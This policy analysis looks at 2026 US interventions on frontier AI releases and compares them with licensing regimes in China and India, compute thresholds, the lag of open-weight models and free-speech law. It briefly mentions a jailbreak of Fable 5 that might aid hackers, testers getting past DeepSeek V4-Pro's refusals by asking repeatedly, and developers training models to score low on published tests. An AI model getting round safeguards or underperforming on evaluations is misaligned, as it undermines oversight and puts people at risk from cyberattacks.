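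A voluntary review can miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

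### Ninety minutes to comply

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with added safeguards, which Anthropic had released to the public days before. The letter required a license before foreign nationals could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

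CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted one anyway and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models. One official's account to Axios supports this. The official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

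Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted officials after one of the company's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, that might help attackers break into computers. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic also called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

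Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and nothing suggests that it reported the jailbreak to gain an advantage. But a future report could come from a company that simply wants to hurt a competitor, and the government had no published procedure for checking a rival's claim before acting on it.

### What an "is informed" letter does

Export control law lets the government restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Normally the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether theirs are on it. When BIS sees a particular risk, it can instead write to a single company to require a license for certain transactions that wouldn't otherwise need one. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first.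 BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip exports to China.

The law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. This is why the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company could not easily ignore the directive while disputing it.

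Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the Commerce Department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

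Mayer Brown finds this use of the law unprecedented in several ways. BIS had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely is not an export, but the directive covered people who only sent questions to Anthropic's servers. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the license requirement applied to every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

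Anthropic had few formal options. It could apply for a license or appeal to an under secretary in the same department, but an appeal does not suspend a requirement unless officials agree to a delay. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review for arbitrary conduct, though a court can still consider whether the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The FRONTIER Act would let courts review its final suspension orders for arbitrary conduct.

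Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive, arguing that it went beyond the statute. The department lifted the controls within days of the lawsuit, which removed most of the reason for a court to rule. HSF Kramer concludes that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating than by suing. If they all negotiate, no court will decide how far the power extends.

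### Permitted customers and the GPT-5.6 delay

On June 26, two weeks after the directive, Lutnick sent another letter allowing "certain trusted partners," listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version intended for the public, remained subject to the controls.

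The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted by arrangement, and Anthropic coordinated with the government to extend access to more organizations, including some abroad. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. HSF Kramer presumes the change was an effort to comply with the directive. It would also make it easier to block only foreigners if similar controls were imposed again.

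OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company said it had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media, since OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone at once. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

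The table compares these interventions with the framework that agencies completed in August.

| Intervention | Legal force | Who chose the early users | Published criteria | How a developer could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Binding license requirement for foreign access | The Commerce Department listed them in its June 26 letter | None | Appeal within the department; narrow court review |
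| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 8 | Request | Unclear; OpenAI shared the names with the government | None | Refuse, and risk a directive like Anthropic's |
| Voluntary framework, from August | None | Developer and government together, under the June order | None; the tests and thresholds are classified | Decline to take part; the order creates no enforceable rights |

The government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently. OpenAI agreed to wait before its launch, while Anthropic had apparently refused and faced an order afterwards. Anthropic had also been fighting the Defense Department since February over limits it wanted on military uses of its models, and the department had labeled it a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that designation. The government's evidence remains secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models were more dangerous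 or its relations with officials were worse.

### A framework that nobody outside has read

In early July, negotiators were still discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear at the end of the month what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary.

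The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified, although the framework itself is not. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

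*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published, and notes that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The three companies that saw the draft could plan their releases around it. A newcomer would have to build a model without knowing whether officials would consider it covered, though the order limits this disadvantage by letting any developer ask the government whether a model qualifies. Open-weight developers may also need the document less, because the tests reportedly won't cover their models.

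Some secrecy is justified, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to score low on it. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can object.

Another difficulty is the NSA's conflict of interest. Its director decides which models the framework covers, while the agency reportedly uses Mythos in cyber operations against foreign adversaries, with help from Anthropic's engineers. An agency that uses a model for spying has a reason to keep it from others, whether or not wider release would be dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest instead encouraged it to approve too much.

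### From June's controls to self-policing

Trump returned to a lighter approach in the autumn with the voluntary White House accord, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On December 3 the six signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to hold a first review by an independent board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not require companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

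Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

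Such a body could become a licensing authority. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that most brokers who deal with the American public must join. It can expel them and so end their business. If the law required AI developers to join a similar organization, the companies that founded it could influence who else was allowed to operate. A voluntary body would not prevent anyone from operating. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the force and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition.

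The Biden administration introduced a control on exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A Commerce Department rule effective November 19 removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip limits.

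The rule bears on whether the June directive was legal. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Supporting the bill weakens its claim that it already had that authority. In the November rule, BIS nevertheless claims some of that authority over chips without waiting for the bill. No published rule now specifically controls model weights, but these changes do not stop the department from sending another developer an "is informed" letter.

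### License or security measure

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump's steps together amount to a license, though none does alone. Without a statute, the government sets the standard, helps decide who gets early access and influences the public release date. The center says a developer that receives a "request" after June 12 knows what may follow if it refuses. It worries most about favoritism. A president could, for example, give his own party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, or delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested.

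Transformer, a publication on AI policy, also calls the result a licensing regime, and "the worst version of one", because officials acted after the release and without agreed tests or thresholds. It doesn't object to licensing itself, and says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

The June controls can be defended as a legitimate security measure. Mayer Brown doubts parts of the legal reasoning but accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for the government's fear that foreign intelligence services would use the models. No other law allowed a quick response, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. Even Anthropic, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), wants the government to be able to block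 unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

The security argument is weakest on the choice of models. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak also worked on its older models, the directive left a known weakness in place, because models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed on sale. Officials could answer that an attacker gains less from jailbreaking a less capable model, but they never published a comparison of those gains, so outsiders cannot check this.

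For 18 days the directive was a true license requirement, though only for one company and foreigners' access to its models. OpenAI's delay did not result from such a requirement, because nothing legally prevented a full launch. The Center for American Progress is right that a credible threat can have the same effect, but the evidence for a continuing system is weaker. No developer is publicly known to have ignored a government request since June, so it is unclear how the government would react if one did.

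The interventions did not reduce the number of frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by November 19, when the blogger Zvi listed them in *AI #195*. But large companies are best able to survive an interruption. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks but continued to sell its older models, while a newcomer with only one product would have lost all its sales. Investors who expect such interruptions may hesitate to fund a newcomer, so the power could discourage entry even if the government never uses it against a small company.

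Chatham House argues that blocking a release does not slow the development of more capable models. It also argues that shutting out foreigners made allies less safe. The European Union obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later. Safety institutes outside the United States also lost a chance to study the model.

### China's registration system

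China's approval system is older and covers far more companies. Under interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The Chinese term, *bei'an*, is usually translated as registration or filing, but officials test the service themselves and can withhold acceptance, so the system works as pre-release approval.

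Many of the criteria are public. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, set out how companies should test their own models. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Without the limit on excessive refusals, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

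The standard for an acceptable answer is largely political. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the list of risks starts with content that undermines the state or the socialist system, then covers discrimination, privacy and commercial violations. Developers know the score they need, but officials also ask questions of their own that developers can't see beforehand.

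The regulator counted 302 accepted services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Several hundred applications that use an accepted model went through a simpler local registration. There are fewer developers than services, because one company can register several services and many services adapt a model that somebody else trained. Even so, prior approval has not reduced Chinese AI to a few companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the Center for American Progress lists among Chinese companies working on frontier models, grew into serious competitors under the system.

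Domestic companies seem to have had roughly equal access. The first group approved, in August 2023, included Baidu and start-ups such as Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba and Tencent opened their chatbots to the public within weeks. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and Apple turned to Chinese partners for AI features on the phones it sells there. The rules therefore help reserve the domestic market for Chinese companies without limiting how many compete.

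China's record weakens the claim that requiring approval always leaves few developers, but it is less informative about approval systems meant to prevent catastrophic risk. Checking a chatbot's answers to a few thousand questions costs little compared with training it. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rarer expertise, and a failed test might have no quick remedy. China also requires approval only for services offered to the public, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without approval. A license that covered training would apply much earlier, before companies had a product to pay for the process.

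### India's two-week permission rule

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory on March 1, 2024, that required platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days. A week earlier, Google's chatbot Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had accused the company of breaking Indian law.

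The ministry did not define an unreliable model or explain how to apply for permission. Read literally, the advisory could have covered almost every language model, since all of them make mistakes. After start-up founders and investors protested, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, wrote on social media on March 4 that it applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. The advisory itself contained no such exemption.

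On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labels but dropped the permission requirement and the report. The government is not known to have granted or refused any permissions in those two weeks, so it is unclear from this episode whether the rule would have reduced the number of developers. The rule's legal basis was also doubtful. The ministry had relied on general duties for internet platforms, and no Indian statute required a permit for AI models, so a second advisory was enough to end the requirement.

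## Whether a cap could be enforced

India withdrew its permission rule before officials had to enforce it. A cap on frontier developers would have to be enforced for years against companies that have the money and staff to train a model and lack only a license. The authority would need to detect a large training run while it was under way, identify who was running it and be able to stop it.

### Tools for finding and stopping a training run

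Most proposals would look for large training runs by tracking computation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. In 2023 high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so regulating them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

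Some laws already set compute thresholds, but they don't require developers to get a license. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

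Developers often rent their chips, so an authority would also need reports from cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models, but the Biden administration did not finish the rule. The closest rule in force is the one on remote access that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November 2026. Exporters of advanced chips need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

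Suppliers must ask foreign data centers who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. After the sale, a data center also needs permission to rent the installed chips to a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers using remote access to train models for restricted companies, and that existing services have 90 days to get a license. A cap would need much the same rules within the United States. The November rule is aimed at foreign companies, so it would not require a cloud company in Texas to report an American customer that rented 10,000 chips.

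Controls on chip sales have the same gap. The United States restricts which countries can buy advanced chips but does not limit how many an American company can buy.

Chips that run only with a valid digital license remain a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that would report their location, prove how much computation a run had used, or refuse to connect to more than a set number of other chips. The connection limit would matter because frontier training needs fast links between thousands of chips. Designers would have to protect all these features from owners who can take the chips apart, possibly with a government's help. New chip designs also take years to reach the market.

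The controls would not cover chips already in use. At the end of 2025 the five best-resourced developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. A quarter of one percent of that, about 15,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed, could perform 10^25 operations in just over three weeks.

### How a fixed threshold loses its hold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

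Epoch AI's list of models allows a rough check. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 and scores seven points higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least sixfold in 21 months, or by a factor of about 2.9 a year.

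Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, that number falls by two-thirds each year, and the law requires a license for training runs above 10^25 operations. The table shows what a developer would need for a 100-day run. It assumes that each H100 works at a third of its peak speed and uses 1.1 kilowatts, the average for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

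| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips | Power | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 35,000 | 38 megawatts | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,700 | 13 megawatts | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 4.3 megawatts | Barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1.4 megawatts | No |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 430 | 0.5 megawatts | No |

The threshold stops covering the capability after about 2.1 years. A capability that initially took 2 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold in under eight months, and one that took 10^27 would do so in a little over four years. The run also becomes easier to hide, since many ordinary data centers also use a few megawatts. After three and a half years, it would need no more than the 750 chips that the November rule lets a restricted company rent without a license.

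Some strong models already take fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24. It scores 22 points above GPT-4 and within two points of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than six months earlier and may have used eleven times as much computation to train it, though that figure is speculative. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10^25 operations, so it would not cover Kimi K2.5 unless the secretary lowered the threshold.

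Lowering the threshold keeps the same level of capability covered but brings in far more developers. A threshold that began at 10^25 operations and fell threefold a year would take about three and a half years to reach the amount of compute used to train Falcon-40B, an open model released in 2023. AI as Normal Technology estimated that training that model cost less than $1 million. An agency that set out to license five companies would then have to monitor everyone who could spend that much.

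### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail leading models by about four months. It compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 with earlier leading models, and counted the open model as having caught up if the older model was not significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months.

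The UK AI Security Institute measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

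DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally made it refuse AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. On tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the comparable closed model, both always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

Other measurements show a longer lag. CAISI, the American testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's next model significantly weaker at hacking than the latest leading models. AISI had also warned that its own result did not predict whether open models would repeat the sharp improvement that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed in April.

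Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* argues that these benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI accepts that its figure may be too low, both for this reason and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. Doubling a gap of four months gives roughly CAISI's estimate of eight. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a smaller gap, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. A range of three to nine months covers all these estimates.

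### Developers outside the country

The strongest open-weight models in these comparisons come from China, so an American cap would not bind their developers. A cap of five licenses would stop a sixth American company, even one that had agreed to inspections, but would not stop Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek.

The sixth company might also take its staff and investors to a country without a cap. It would still need chips, and most of the best ones are subject to American export rules. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempts those going to American companies that meet reporting requirements. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption. One that moved to France would not face this restriction, so the United States would have to persuade its allies to adopt the cap or restrict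 chip exports to them as well.

Chip controls are also the main way American law can slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, partly because American companies are making it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs (distillation). But DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If that works, export controls will become less effective, and so will any cap that relies on them.

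The size of the American lead limits how much a cap could slow American companies without letting Chinese ones overtake them. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay Qian published in December 2026, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If the lead were six months and a cap delayed American models by a year, the most capable developer would be a Chinese company outside the American licensing system.

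Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, doubts that a larger American lead would end the argument over slowing down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations have put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the past year, yet the perception that China is catching up has persisted. She concludes that the required lead depends more on anxiety than on benchmarks, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. That is a good reason to reject the claim that any American restraint hands China the lead, but a plan to delay a capability by several years would still need China's agreement.

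### "A few years of time"

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2023 that licensing would buy at most "a few years of time", based partly on progress in image classifiers. The compute needed to train a classifier of fixed quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes more than four years, compared with about two at the threefold yearly rate estimated for language models.

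Later releases suggest that their prediction was too favorable to licensing. Suppose the United States had required a license for training runs above 10^25 operations in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. In April 2024 the French company Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B, which took an estimated 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train and roughly equals the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3 clearly passed GPT-4 that December. The license would have limited GPT-4's level of capability to license holders for 13 to 21 months. Both companies could learn from research that others had published freely, so a stricter regime might have preserved that advantage for longer, but it would have had to restrict far more than training runs.

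Defenders of licensing reply that developing frontier models remains expensive. O'Gara and colleagues note that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year for a decade, and that developers at that level typically use more than 100,000 H100s. A site of that size is hard to hide. If the licensing threshold rose as the leading developers advanced, as Belfield proposes, the authority would always have a few large companies to watch, even as older capabilities spread.

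They can also argue that a delay is enough if people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months may be enough to fix much software, but not to prepare a vaccine against a biological weapon.

However, the preparation time exists without a cap. The leaders are months ahead because of their money, chips and staff, and reducing them from eight to five would not slow Moonshot. A law could lengthen the preparation time by making the leaders withhold a model from the public while defenders used it, or by limiting distillation and chip sales. The government can take all of these measures regardless of how many developers hold licenses.

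### What American courts might allow

Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a cap. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic or political importance. The export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026 concerns foreigners' access and is unlikely to support a limit on how many American companies may train models.

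A statute would then face free speech claims. The best-known precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who in the 1990s needed a government license to publish an encryption program. In 1996, a federal court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

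Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply that distinction to AI. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They expect courts not to protect model weights, which they compare to object code because nobody expresses ideas by discussing trillions of parameters one at a time. They also expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it, so even a license that applied only to weights would affect some protected speech.

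The law calls a government barrier to speech before it happens a prior restraint. Courts accept some licensing systems of this kind if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judges, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think a license for AI models could meet these conditions. Its chances would depend on whether a court saw the safety tests as aimed at what a model says or at what it can do:

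- If the tests restrict particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.
- If they are neutral about content, the rule need only be substantially related to an important interest.

Courts have restricted software for what it does, including a program that simulates nuclear reactors and code for making untraceable guns. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the case would help a government that feared AI-assisted biological weapons, but are less sure that courts would accept the more abstract danger of losing control of AI as grounds for restrictions.

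A numerical cap would be harder to defend than licensing alone. If the cap were five, a sixth applicant might pass every safety test, and the government would have to justify refusing it because five others had already passed. Under the stricter standard, a judge could ask why inspections and security rules would not protect the public while restricting the speech of fewer developers. Under the looser standard, the government would not have to choose the least restrictive measure, so a cap might survive if officials could show that having more developers in itself adds to the risk.

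Licensing research would be harder still. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the test that came out of the case requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the same test to a system for classifying AI research, and they think the government lacks the kind of direct evidence it had about the bomb. They expect academic research to get the strongest protection.

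Published research is one of the main reasons a compute threshold stops working. Congress could license every large training run in the country and still be unable to stop an American university from publishing a method that lets an unlicensed company get the same result with a third of the computation.
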